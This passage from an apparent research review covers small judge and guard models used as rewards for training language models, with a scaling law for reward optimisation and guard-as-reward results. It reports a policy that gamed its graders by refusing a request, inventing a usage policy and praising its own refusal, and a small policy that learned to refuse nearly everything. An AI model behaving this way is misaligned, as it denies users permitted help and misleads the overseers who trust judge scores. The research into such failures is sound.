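But the policy earned its high ratings by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 gave these responses high ratings. GPT-4.1 was the grader of a public benchmark, where the policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even these models, which are far larger than one billion parameters, failed to recognise improper refusals once a policy had trained against a judge that imitated one of them. Adding reasoning to a small judge is therefore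 unlikely to prevent the problem on its own.

Reasoning also uses up much of the compute that a small judge saves. Liu and colleagues used 32 processors to run the reasoning judge, as many as they used to train the policy. The smallest judges may not reason reliably either. Before any extra training, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 often skipped the reasoning when asked to do it.

### What more preference data buys

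Better data made small judges more accurate on fixed tests. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much it improves the answers that developers can get out of a judge. If $M$ is the number of comparisons in the judge's training data and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed from the starting policy, the law for the achievable gain in quality is

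$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The reasoning behind it assumes that answer quality follows a bell curve and that answers are random draws from it. The best of $n$ draws is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average when $n$ is large. A dataset with $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, so it cannot help a policy find anything better than the best of those. A policy that stays within a divergence of $K$ has a similar ceiling, at $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations above the average. The lower ceiling applies. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimization cannot improve the true quality of the answers and risks exploiting the judge's errors.

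The researchers tested how the amount of training data affects scalar reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for training. Each trained judge then picked the best of up to 8,192 candidate answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average quality of its picks across all numbers of candidates. The square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak quality at 0.6 billion parameters, 98.9% at 1.7 billion and 97.2% at 4 billion.

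Because the same form fits all three, the returns to data shrink in the same way at each size:

| Comparisons | Share of the total gain between 600 and 300,000 |
|---|---|
| From 600 to 6,000 | 41% |
| From 6,000 to 60,000 | 36% |
| From 60,000 to 300,000 | 23% |

Increasing to 3 million comparisons would add another 30% of that total if the law still held. The first 5,400 extra comparisons would therefore add more than the last 2.7 million.

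Each share may represent a different amount of quality for judges of different sizes. Aouad and colleagues plot the gains for each model but do not list the slopes, and their theory has no term for the judge's size. A developer therefore can't use the law to work out whether a 0.6-billion-parameter judge can match one with 4 billion, or how many comparisons it would need.

The exact form is also less certain for the smallest model. A straight line in $\log M$, without the square root, fits its results almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels contain random errors. In that case, each tenfold increase in data would produce the same gain. The tests covered selecting and reweighting existing answers, but not training a policy, which can produce answers that the starting policy would almost never write.

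### Guard models as the reward

Since guards can't penalise unnecessary refusals, a policy trained on a guard's approval alone has an easy way out. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, used a different reward in an experiment from October 2025. They considered systems in which a guard reads each answer and blocks it if the probability of harm, $t$, reaches 0.5. Their reward was

$$R = |t - 0.5|$$

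The policy receives the highest reward when the guard classifies an answer as safe or harmful with high confidence. A clearly harmful answer is rewarded as much as a clearly safe one, on the assumption that the guard will catch it. This is meant to steer the policy away from borderline answers, where guards make most of their mistakes.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with three guards as the only reward. GPT-4.1 rated the whole system's output, counting a blocked answer as harmless but unhelpful.

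| Guard | Parameters | Helpfulness before | After | Harmfulness before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 billion | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 2.99 | 2.10 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Granite Guardian HAP | 125 million | 3.02 | 2.71 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

All three guards made the system safer. Harmfulness fell by 0.35 and 0.37 with the two smaller guards and by 0.17 with the largest, but the systems with the smaller guards were much more harmful than the largest guard's system before training and still more harmful after it. Most of the initial difference comes from the guards themselves, since the untrained policy was the same in each case.

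Helpfulness varied less consistently with guard size. It was almost unchanged with the largest guard, fell by 0.89 with the 2-billion-parameter guard, and fell by only 0.31 with the guard one-sixteenth of that size. Ball and Haupt conclude that a guard needs some minimum ability to serve as a reward. That is plausible, but the smaller drop with the smallest guard shows that parameter count is a poor measure of this ability. The guards come from different companies and learned different definitions of harm, and the smallest is a classifier for toxic language. An experiment with one policy and three unrelated guards can't establish where a minimum would lie.

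The size of the policy mattered too. With the 8-billion-parameter guard as its only reward, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. When Ball and Haupt added the score of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model to the reward, the same policy's overall helpfulness rose 0.13 points above its level before training, and its harmfulness still fell by 0.09.
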